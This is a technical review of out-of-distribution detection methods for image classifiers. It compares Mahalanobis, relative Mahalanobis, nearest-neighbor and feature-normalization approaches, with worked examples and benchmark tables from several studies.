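| Training set | Near-OOD AUROC, plain | Near-OOD AUROC, relative | Far-OOD AUROC, plain | Far-OOD AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.41% | 89.83% | 90.15% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.86% | 80.17% | 69.29% | 82.97% |
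| ImageNet-1K | 78.97% | 80.03% | 92.57% | 92.59% |

For CIFAR-100, the relative distance ignores at least 413 of the 512 directions and still detects far-OOD inputs much better than the standard Mahalanobis distance. In that network, the ignored directions must have added more noise than signal, even for images plainly different from the training data. Whether shared directions reveal far-OOD inputs therefore depends on the network and can't be predicted from the definition of the score.

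### Networks fine-tuned on the training classes

The 2021 results also showed that fine-tuning reduces the benefit, and later results on larger models agree. Janiak and colleagues found that the plain and relative distances had the same average FPR95, 37.2%, over 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The relative distance was better on seven and worse on five, and the difference was never more than 2.7 points. It helped most on models pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. On NINCO, some of these models performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned versions, or better, when using the relative distance.

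Their measurements of the features suggest why. Fine-tuning tended to increase the spread between class means while leaving the spread within classes about the same. This raises $b$, the variance of the class means relative to the variance within classes, so subtraction removes less of each direction's contribution. Without fine-tuning, the features vary along many directions that have little to do with the ImageNet classes. These directions have a small $b$, so the relative distance removes most of the noise they would add.

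## How does nearest-neighbor scoring work, and when does it beat a Gaussian fit?

The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances summarize the training features with means and covariance matrices. Nearest-neighbor scoring keeps the features themselves, so it makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

### The algorithm

Sun and colleagues run all $N$ training inputs through the network once, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results:

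$$z_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x_i) \rVert}$$

For a new input, the detector computes $z$ in the same way, measures its Euclidean distance to every stored vector, and takes the $k$-th smallest distance as the score:

$$S(x) = r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The threshold $\lambda$ should come from held-out images, because each training image is its own nearest neighbor at a distance of zero. The method needs no class labels and no matrix inversion.

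The distance between two normalized vectors depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them, since $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$. It is 0 for vectors with the same direction, about 1.41 for vectors at right angles, and 2 for opposite vectors. Without normalization, FPR95 was 61 points higher on the ImageNet network that Sun and colleagues tested.

Using a $k$ above 1 protects the detector from stray training images. Suppose the stored directions are 0°, 10° and 20°, plus one odd image at 90°. A new input at 88° is only 0.03 from its nearest neighbor, so it looks familiar with $k = 1$. Its second-nearest neighbor is 68° away, at a distance of 1.12, so it stands out with $k = 2$ compared with an input at 12°, whose second-nearest distance is only 0.14.

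### Distance as an estimate of density

A large distance to the $k$-th neighbor indicates that training features are sparse around the input. A ball around $z$ that just reaches this neighbor contains $k$ of the $N$ stored points. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{N\,v\,r_k(z)^{d-1}}$$

Here $v$ is a constant, and the exponent is $d-1$ because normalized vectors with $d$ features lie on the surface of a sphere. The estimated density falls as $r_k$ grows, so rejecting large distances is the same as rejecting low densities.

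With 512 features, a 1% larger distance divides the estimated density by about 160. The density values are therefore of little use, but the detector uses only their order.

Sun and colleagues also prove an optimality theorem. They assume that a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs are outliers, and that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere the in-distribution density is below a certain level, and never fall elsewhere. If the densities were known, the best rule would accept an input when its probability of being in-distribution is at least some chosen $\beta$. The theorem states that nearest-neighbor scoring makes exactly the same decisions as this rule with estimated densities, provided the distance threshold is

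$$\lambda = \left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\epsilon\,v\,N\,c_0}\right)^{\frac{1}{d-1}}$$

where $c_0$ is the density of outliers in the region where they occur.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The proof places the edge of the outlier region at exactly the density where the rule switches from accepting to rejecting, so the agreement follows almost directly from the definitions. Any detector that thresholds an estimated density, including one that fits a single Gaussian, would satisfy a similar theorem. The assumption about outliers also excludes the hardest cases, where outlier features fall among the training features.

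The theorem therefore depends on how good the density estimate is. Sun and colleagues cite a two-term bound on the estimate's average error, with terms $(k/N)^{1/(d-1)}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$. A larger $k$ reduces the second term by using more points, but increases the first by widening the ball. With 50,000 training images, 512 features and $k = 50$, the first term is 0.987. A million times more images would reduce it only to 0.960. The bound gives little assurance for real networks, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

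### Where a Gaussian should lose, and where it should win

A Gaussian fit fails when the training features surround an empty region. Suppose 100 features are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 5 around the origin. Their mean is the origin and their variance is 12.5 in each direction, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is $\lVert f \rVert^2 / 12.5$. The example skips normalization to keep the geometry in two dimensions.

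| Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 4th-nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| A new point on the ring | 2 | about 0.5 |
| The center, (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Outside the ring, (10, 0) | 8 | about 5.1 |

Both detectors reject the point outside the ring. But the Mahalanobis detector gives the center the lowest possible distance score, even though no training feature lies within 5 units of it. The same thing can happen when a class's images fall into two separate clusters, because the class mean may lie in the gap between them.

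A Gaussian fit works better when outliers differ slightly from the training data in a direction where the data varies very little. Suppose an input is off by 1 unit in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and variation in the other directions puts its $k$-th neighbor 5 units away. The deviation raises the neighbor distance only from 5 to about 5.1, which is easy to miss. But it adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is about three standard deviations of that score in a network with 512 features.

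Kamoi and Kobayashi's results showed that such directions matter in practice. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. The highest-variance directions, which dominate Euclidean distance, were the least useful for recognizing CIFAR-100 images as outliers.

To show that real features violate the Gaussian assumption, Sun and colleagues applied the Henze–Zirkler test for multivariate normality, which rejected normality for every class at the 5% significance level. This confirms that the features are not exactly Gaussian, but with thousands of examples, the test can reject normality because of deviations too small to affect detection.

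### The results of 2022

Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbor scoring with a Gaussian fit on ResNets with ordinary training and with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. For ordinary training, the Gaussian detector was the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues, and for contrastive training it was SSD+, the version of SSD that uses labels. The figures are averages over five outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet-1K.

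| Training set | Training | FPR95, Gaussian fit | FPR95, nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 37.94% | 29.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 16.52% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet-1K | ordinary | 87.43% | 54.68% |
| ImageNet-1K | contrastive | 63.24% | 38.47% |

Nearest neighbors had the better average every time, though the Mahalanobis distance did better on some outlier sets. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the advantage of nearest neighbors was mainly that their FPR95 varied less from set to set. The Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 ranged from 6.02% on iSUN to 83.50% on Places, both sets of scenes. In the first version of the paper, which reported a slightly different average of 30.77% for nearest neighbors, their FPR95 ranged from 24.53% to 50.90%. In that version the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets and much worse on the other two.

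Nearest neighbors also did not clearly beat the output-based scores on the ordinary ImageNet network. Their FPR95 was better than energy's (54.68% against 58.41%), but their AUROC was worse (84.37% against 86.17%). They did very well on Textures, with an FPR95 of 10.90%, but on Places their FPR95 was 78.15%, worse than softmax confidence's 73.99%. With contrastive training, they beat all the other methods in the comparison by a wide margin.

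Dropping the Gaussian assumption was not enough by itself to improve detection. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 features, two methods that don't assume Gaussian features did far worse than SSD+. The local outlier factor had an FPR95 of 40.06%, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, had 52.27%.

The comparisons also don't show how much of the gain came from normalization. Lee and colleagues did not normalize features for their Mahalanobis detector, so the two methods in the ordinary-training rows probably differ in both normalization and the kind of distance. The contrastive rows are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not state whether they normalized the features before computing the Mahalanobis distance, as Sehwag and colleagues' algorithm does. They also describe SSD+ as fitting a Gaussian to each class, whereas Sehwag and colleagues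 fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features in their main experiments. The 24.77-point gap on ImageNet may therefore not be a comparison with SSD+ as its inventors used it.

### Choosing k and storing the features

Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the first $k$ neighbors worked about as well as using only the distance to the $k$-th.

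Nearest-neighbor scoring needs more memory as the training set grows. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, storing the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 GB. The Mahalanobis detector stores about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 MB.

Storing only a random 1% of the features solves most of this problem by cutting storage to about 100 MB. The best $k$ falls from 1,000 to 10, so the neighborhood still covers the same share of the stored images. FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18% with contrastive training, and fell from 54.68% to 54.32% with ordinary training.

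Search was fast even with the full set. Using Faiss, a library for searching large collections of vectors, Sun and colleagues processed an image in 10.31 milliseconds with all the features and in 7.04 with 1% of them, which is as fast as computing softmax confidence alone. They report 35.83 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance, but this probably reflects their implementation, since computing that distance on whitened features takes about 6 million multiplications per image and an exhaustive neighbor search takes about 2.5 billion.

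Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that nearest-neighbor scoring also requires keeping an index of stored features and updating it whenever the reference data change. As a compromise, they group the training feature vectors into clusters and store only the minimum and maximum of each feature in each cluster. An input's anomaly score rises with the number of these ranges it falls outside.

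### Distances in many dimensions

A more basic objection is that nearest neighbors may mean little when there are many features. For random points with independent coordinates, the nearest and farthest points become almost equally distant as the number of dimensions grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate this with 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube expected to contain ten of the points needs sides of length 0.9958, because $0.9958^{2048} \approx 10/50{,}000$, so a point's neighborhood spans almost the full range of every feature.

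They also derive a bound on how well the estimated density separates familiar inputs from outliers. If $\Delta$ is the true gap in average density between the two groups, the estimated gap is at least

$$\Delta - O\left(\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

The subtracted error grows with the number of features $d$. This weakens the guarantee, but detection doesn't necessarily get worse, since the estimate may be more accurate than the bound implies. Trained features are also far from evenly scattered. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, a few components held most of the variance, so neighbors there should be more meaningful than in the cube.

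Ghosal and colleagues' remedy, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, changes training so that each logit sums only its $s$ largest weighted features. The network therefore has to base each prediction on a small subset of features. After training, the method computes the usual neighbor distance on the normalized features, using all of them despite its name.

On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered average FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% without reducing classification accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, FPR95 fell from 18.50% to 14.99% on far-OOD inputs and from 58.34% to 50.10% on near-OOD inputs. The energy score on an ordinary network had a near-OOD FPR95 of 50.64%. The method requires retraining, so a post-hoc detector can't use it. The improvement also doesn't establish that high dimension was the original problem, because retraining changes what the features represent.

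### Combining neighbors with other scores

Two later methods keep the network as it is and add a second source of information to the neighbor distance. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the idea that a classifier is good at spotting near-OOD inputs between two classes, where it is unsure, while distances are better at spotting far-OOD inputs. Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two kinds of score. Let $E(x)$ be the energy with its sign reversed, so that high values mean familiar inputs. NNGuide computes

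$$E(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} E(x_i) \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the features of $x$ and those of the stored image $x_i$. The sum covers the $k$ stored images with the largest products $E(x_i)\cos\theta_i$, so it favors neighbors that the classifier itself finds familiar. By default, NNGuide stores 1% of the training features and sets $k = 10$. It rejects inputs with low scores.

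In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose every stored image has features (2, 0). An input at the class mean then scores about 4.1. An input at (2, 10) has the same energy but a very different direction from the stored images, so its score is only 0.8 and NNGuide detects an outlier that energy alone misses. An input at (20, 0) has the same direction as the stored images and an energy term ten times larger, so its score rises to about 40 and NNGuide accepts it.

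Park and colleagues prove that the score cannot be positive for inputs at a normalized distance of at least 2 from every stored image. Since 2 is the largest possible distance, reached only when two feature vectors point in exactly opposite directions, the guarantee covers almost no inputs.

The experimental results are stronger. These are average FPR95 values over five outlier sets for networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

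| Network | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.01% | 44.58% | 42.73% | 27.81% |
| MobileNet | 88.70% | 64.87% | 74.24% | 65.92% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.44% | 39.34% | 54.45% | 34.20% |
| RegNet | 24.73% | 32.15% | 31.26% | 16.53% |

NNGuide was the best of the four on three networks and close to the best on MobileNet. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it improved on the energy score by less than two points. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain to that network's weaker features and outputs.

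Weighting the neighbors by their energy was an important part of the gain. On ResNet-50, multiplying energy by the ordinary neighbor similarity gave an FPR95 of 33.53%, and NNGuide without the weights gave 36.23%. The weighted neighbor term alone, without the input's own energy, gave 30.31%.

The table also shows how much the relative performance of nearest neighbors and a Gaussian fit depends on the network. Plain nearest neighbors beat the Mahalanobis distance only narrowly on ResNet-50 and RegNet, and lost by 15 points on ViT-B/16. Sun and colleagues had tested another ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K and found that nearest neighbors won on all four outlier sets, so architecture alone evidently does not determine which distance works better.

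*COMBOOD* adds a nearest-neighbor score, computed from normalized penultimate features, to a Mahalanobis score, computed from the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. These extremes restore some of the magnitude information that normalization removes. *COMBOOD* fits a single Gaussian to them without labels, and the distance takes little compute because each layer contributes only two values.

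| Training set | Near-OOD AUROC, neighbors | Near-OOD AUROC, combined | Far-OOD AUROC, neighbors | Far-OOD AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64% | 91.13% | 92.96% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18% | 78.76% | 82.40% | 85.86% |
| ImageNet-1K | 80.81% | 81.38% | 98.01% | 98.44% |

The gains are mostly small, and on CIFAR-100 the combination hurts near-OOD detection. The far-OOD gain there is uneven, with AUROC rising from 84.15% to 97.69% on SVHN but falling from 82.36% to 77.74% on handwritten digits. The method adds the two scores without weighting them by reliability, so a poor Mahalanobis score can make the combined score worse than the neighbor score alone.

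### The reversal of 2025

Newer evidence favors the Gaussian fit. When Müller and Hein normalized the features before fitting the Mahalanobis detector, it beat nearest neighbors on all 44 of their ImageNet classifiers. Its average FPR95 was 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbors and 44.8% for NNGuide. On CIFAR-100, the normalized Gaussian fit won on seven of eight networks and nearly tied on the eighth.

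Even without normalization, the Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbors on 35 of the 44 ImageNet networks. Its worst loss by far was on a ResNet-50 trained contrastively, the kind of network on which Sun and colleagues had reported their best ImageNet results. On that network, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5%, compared with 47.0% for nearest neighbors, but normalizing the features lowered it to 44.5%. Much of the advantage of nearest neighbors in 2022 may therefore have come from normalization rather than from avoiding the Gaussian assumption.

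## Why does normalizing feature length change the results?

L2 normalization divides a feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) point the same way but have lengths of 5 and 50, so they are 45 apart. After normalization, both become (0.6, 0.8). When nearest-neighbor scoring uses normalized vectors, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them.

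### Nearest neighbors with and without normalization

Normalizing feature length lowered the FPR95 of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor score by 61.05 points on their contrastively trained ImageNet ResNet-50. Without normalization, FPR95 was about 99.5%, worse than scoring images at random.

They attribute this to feature length. In that network, familiar images had longer feature vectors than outliers, and two long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small. Suppose a familiar image and its nearest stored neighbor both have features of length 30, at an angle of 20°. The distance between them is 10.4. An outlier has features of length 6, and its nearest stored neighbor has length 8 and is 60° away. The distance between them is only 7.2, so the outlier looks more familiar. After normalization, the distance is 0.35 for the familiar image and 1 for the outlier, so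 the familiar image correctly looks more familiar.

This explanation works only if some of the stored features are short too. If every training image had features of length 30, an outlier of length 6 would be at least 24 away from all of them, and the raw distance would detect it easily. So the problem depends on how much length varies within the training set, as well as on how it differs between familiar images and outliers.

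### Lengths under a Gaussian model

People used the Mahalanobis detector for years without normalization. Müller and Hein investigated why it works well on some networks and badly on others of similar quality. Their main example is a SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy but has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. A ViT-B/16 trained with augreg, a carefully tuned recipe of data augmentation and regularization, has a lower accuracy of 84.5% but also a lower FPR95 of 31.3%.

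If the features of a class really were Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly constant. Let the Gaussian have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and let $m_i$ be the coordinate of the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. Rotating the features onto the eigenvectors leaves their length unchanged and makes the coordinates independent, so the means and variances of the squared coordinates simply add up:

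$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\lVert f \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4 m_i^2 \lambda_i\right)$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the squared length differs from its mean by at least $\epsilon$ is at most this variance divided by $\epsilon^2$, which is the lemma Müller and Hein prove.

If there are 1,024 features, each with a variance of 1, and the class mean has length 32, the feature vector's squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 78. Its length is then about 45, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, or only 2%.

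The lemma gives only a weak guarantee when a few directions hold most of the variance, as they do in many networks. Müller and Hein therefore also sampled from Gaussians with the means and tied covariance estimated from SwinV2-B's features. These samples varied little in length, while the real training features varied far more, both between and within classes, and their lengths had a heavy-tailed distribution.

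Quantile plots showed the same departure from the Gaussian model in individual directions. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each feature vector, projected the result onto a direction, divided by the standard deviation, and plotted the quantiles against those of a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would lie on a straight diagonal. Features from SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Normalizing feature length moved the curves closer to the diagonal in every direction plotted.

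Variation in feature length is enough to produce tails heavier than a Gaussian's, because a longer vector also tends to deviate more from its class mean. Suppose half the points come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.32. The overall variance is about 1, but about 1.2% of the points lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian.

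### The damage to the tied covariance

Differences in length between classes cause a separate problem. Suppose two equally large classes have feature vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The first class has short vectors, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the second has vectors three times as long, with a standard deviation of 3. The tied variance is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. Images of the first class then have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 200 from their class mean, and images of the second have 1,800.

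A threshold that accepts 95% of all images has to be about 1,900, so an outlier near the first class can be three times as far from the class mean as that class's own images and still pass. Dividing every vector by its length would give both classes about the same spread, so a single covariance matrix would fit them both.

To measure the mismatch in real networks, Müller and Hein compare the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class with the tied covariance:

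$$A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

For a unit vector $u$ in whitened space, $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative error of the tied variance for class $c$ in that direction. Squaring this error and averaging it over all directions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

The variance-alignment score is the average of this quantity over the classes, and lower is better. In the two-class example the relative errors are −0.8 and 0.8, so the score is 0.64. The table compares the scores of five real networks with their FPR95 before normalization, averaged over the five usual outlier sets. All five networks were pretrained on datasets larger than ImageNet-1K. The augreg2 network started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg one but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentation.

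| Network | Alignment score, raw | Alignment score, normalized | FPR95, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% |

A score of 0.26 means the tied variance is typically wrong by about 50% for a given class and direction, and a score of 0.12 means it is typically wrong by about 35%. Normalization lowered the score on ten of the eleven networks measured, the exception being the augreg ViT.

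However, the scores don't match the networks' ranking by FPR95. ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the worst scores but the best FPR95 in the table, while the augreg2 ViT has a fairly good score and the worst FPR95. So misaligned variances are only part of the explanation.

If the fit were perfect, the familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects would be spread evenly over the classes. On SwinV2-B, they came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 afterwards. Rejecting 5% of the ImageNet validation images at random would affect about 920 classes, since each class has only 50 images. Normalization makes the errors more even but leaves much of the imbalance.

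### Short features pass as familiar

On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rose with feature length, for familiar images and outliers alike. Outliers with short features therefore passed, whatever their direction.

Müller and Hein confirmed the effect of length by multiplying the features of the NINCO outliers by a constant while leaving those of the familiar images unchanged. Doubling the outliers' features reduced FPR95 to zero. Halving them raised FPR95 to 100%, and it stayed there as the constant shrank to zero, at which point every outlier had the same all-zero feature vector. This detector therefore treats feature vectors at or near the origin as familiar.

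The detector can accept the origin, even though it models the data as clusters around class means, because typical distances from those means are large in high dimensions. With 1,024 features, a training image has an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,024 from its class mean. The squared distance from the origin to a class mean is $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$. If classes with long features have inflated $\Sigma$, this can be well below 1,024 for a class with short features. The origin is then closer to that mean than the average training image is to its own class mean, so the detector accepts it.

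### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, normalizes the training features before computing the class means and the tied covariance, and normalizes each new input's features before scoring it. It has no settings to tune and adds almost no computation. They applied it to both the plain and the relative distance on 44 publicly available networks. The table gives the average FPR95.

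| Outlier sets | Plain | Plain, normalized | Relative | Relative, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Near-OOD (NINCO and SSB-hard) | 62.5% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| NINCO alone | 53.8% | 42.9% | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Far-OOD | 29.1% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 29.3% |

Normalization improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks and the relative distance on 39. The normalized plain distance also had a lower average than any output-based score in the comparison. The gain on NINCO, the set without mislabeled images, was larger than the average gain, so errors in the test sets can't explain it.

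Normalization also removes most of the reason to prefer the relative distance. On near-OOD inputs, the relative distance scored 3.7 points higher than the plain distance before normalization and 0.4 points lower afterwards. Perhaps normalization and the relative distance partly remove the same noise. On far-OOD inputs, the plain distance was 6.3 points better when both used normalized features.

The averages hide large differences between networks:

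| Network | Five sets, raw | Five sets, normalized | NINCO, raw | NINCO, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 27.8% | 18.8% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with CLIP | 43.2% | 28.1% | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
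| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |

Normalizing feature length helped contrastively trained networks the most. On the contrastive ImageNet network, it made the plain Mahalanobis distance more accurate than nearest neighbors. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where the distance's FPR95 fell from 78.65% to 17.55% on a contrastive ResNet-34, compared with 22.47% for nearest neighbors, and from 81.77% to 18.59% on a contrastive ResNet-50, compared with 19.48%. A likely reason for the larger gains is that contrastive training compares images by the direction of their feature vectors, so it does little to keep lengths uniform.

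These results depend on weighting directions by their variance as well as discarding length. Müller and Hein also scored inputs by the cosine of the angle to a reference vector for each class, which ignores length but doesn't use a covariance matrix. With SwinV2-B, this score had an FPR95 of 45.9% on NINCO, compared with 31.3% for the normalized Mahalanobis distance. A cosine-based or nearest-neighbor method did better than the normalized Mahalanobis distance on NINCO for only two of the 44 networks.

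### Simple noise images

Normalization improved results less uniformly on the 17 sets of simple synthetic images than on natural outliers. The CLIP-based ViT-B/16 went from failing 14 sets to failing none, and another ViT-B/16 went from failing all 17 to failing none. Of the 39 networks with published results, 4 passed every test before normalization and 19 did afterwards.

The other 20 networks still failed at least one set after normalization. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K failed 16 sets before normalization and 15 after, and a DeiT3-B/16 with the same training data went from 14 to 15. Of the 20 networks, 16 had been trained only on ImageNet-1K. Normalization prevents an image from passing merely because its features are short, but some networks evidently also map bland or noisy images to feature directions similar to those of training images.

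### Networks that normalization does not help

Two of the three networks on which normalization hurt the plain distance are a base and a large ViT, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the augreg recipe. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base model and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. On the base model, ViT-B/16, feature lengths vary little, the quantile plots are close to the diagonal, and length doesn't correlate with the Mahalanobis distance. Normalization therefore had no problem to correct on that model, and it probably discarded a little useful information.

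Even closely related networks can differ in how much their feature lengths vary. The augreg2 ViT has the same architecture and pretrained weights as the augreg ViT and classifies slightly better, but its feature lengths vary widely, and its FPR95 without normalization is more than twice as high. Müller and Hein do not explain why the original recipe gives such regular features. However, someone choosing a detector can check for this regularity without outliers by measuring the spread of feature lengths on training images.

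The third exception is the ordinary ResNet-50, where two opposite changes nearly cancel. Near-OOD FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4%, while far-OOD FPR95 rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, with a larger near-OOD improvement. The far-OOD increase was larger for the relative distance, whose FPR95 rose from 61.2% to 75.7% on ResNet-50 and from 50.8% to 71.4% on ResNet-101. Since normalization removes only length, feature length in these networks probably helped to detect images that differ plainly from the training data.

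### Length as evidence of familiarity

Several methods treat feature length itself as a useful signal. *T2FNorm* (2023) argues that when a network's features come out of a ReLU, each active feature indicates a pattern learned from the training data, so an image with few of those patterns should have a short feature vector. The paper measures how well a network separates familiar images from outliers by dividing the feature length of the familiar images by that of the outliers.

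*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the length of an image's activations at a chosen stage of the network as the detection score, and treats images with short activations as unfamiliar. The usual training loss supports this, because longer features enlarge the logits and so reduce the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. To choose the stage without real outliers, the method makes artificial ones from training images and picks the stage where the training images' activations are longest relative to those of the artificial outliers. A weakness noted in the paper is that unrecognizable or adversarial images can also activate a network's filters strongly.

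Length is also closely related to confidence. Ignoring the constants $b_c$, the logits equal the length of the feature vector times the logits of its direction. If a direction alone gives logits of 0.2 and 0.1, a length of 10 gives logits of 2 and 1 and a confidence of 0.73. A length of 50 gives the same predicted class, but with logits of 10 and 5 and a confidence of 0.993.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses this relation to argue for keeping length and direction separate. It fits a flexible density model to the features and finds that normalizing them first strongly improves far-OOD detection when CIFAR-10 is the training set. With normalized features, images whose original vectors were longer also tended to have more probable directions and more accurate predictions. This correlation disappeared with raw features. Including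 length can therefore make a density model worse even when length correlates with how probable the direction is.

Outliers do not always have shorter features. Müller and Hein measured feature lengths in a range of standard ImageNet networks, with and without extra pretraining, and found that NINCO images often had longer features than ImageNet images, while synthetic noise tended to have shorter ones. They attribute earlier findings that outliers have shorter features mostly to simple networks with far more training than usual, and they suggest that using length as a score may require special training. Some methods train with normalized features for this purpose.

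The evidence that outliers have shorter feature vectors is strongest for noise and bland images, and for some convolutional networks, such as the contrastive ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues. The evidence is weak for natural images and large pretrained networks.

Even where feature length is informative, the plain Mahalanobis distance can use it in the wrong direction. A length score rates short vectors as more likely to be out-of-distribution, but the Mahalanobis detector on SwinV2-B rated them as more likely to be in-distribution. Normalizing before computing the distance can therefore make sense even if length is evidence.

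### Dividing by a power of the length

Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalization adjustable. They divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$:

$$\phi_\beta(f) = \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert^{\beta}}, \qquad \lVert \phi_\beta(f) \rVert = \lVert f \rVert^{1-\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary L2 normalization. With $\beta = 0.5$, lengths of 5 and 50 become about 2.2 and 7.1, so the longer vector is only about three times as long. With $\beta = 2$, they become 0.2 and 0.02, which reverses their order. Negative values of $\beta$ increase the differences in length. The detector computes its means and covariance after the scaling, so only relative lengths matter.

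They first searched for the best $\beta$ using the outliers themselves, trying values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The best value was sometimes negative and varied widely between networks and even between outlier sets, so no fixed value can suit every case.

To choose $\beta$ without outliers, the method uses held-out training images to compute $P(\beta)$, a number that summarizes the geometry of the scaled features. It averages $P$ at the two ends of the range of $\beta$, then picks the $\beta$ in between where $P$ is farthest from that average. This point is a peak for most networks and a trough for some. If the curve has no clear turning point, the method picks the $\beta$ with the highest $P$. This rule is a heuristic that treats peaks and troughs alike, and the chosen $\beta$ can depend on where the range ends.

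The table shows FPR95 averaged over the five outlier sets, first for 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K and then for a larger group that includes them.

| Distance | Networks | No normalization | L2 normalization | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative | 12 | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Plain | 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative | 21 | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

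Ordinary normalization helped less here than in the 44-network test. The choice of networks is one reason, but the two studies also report different results for the same network. For the augreg ViT-B/16 without normalization, Janiak and colleagues report an FPR95 of 35.7%, ten points higher than Müller and Hein do, so their evaluation setups must have differed. In both studies, normalization made detection with this network worse, raising Janiak and colleagues' FPR95 to 38.7%.

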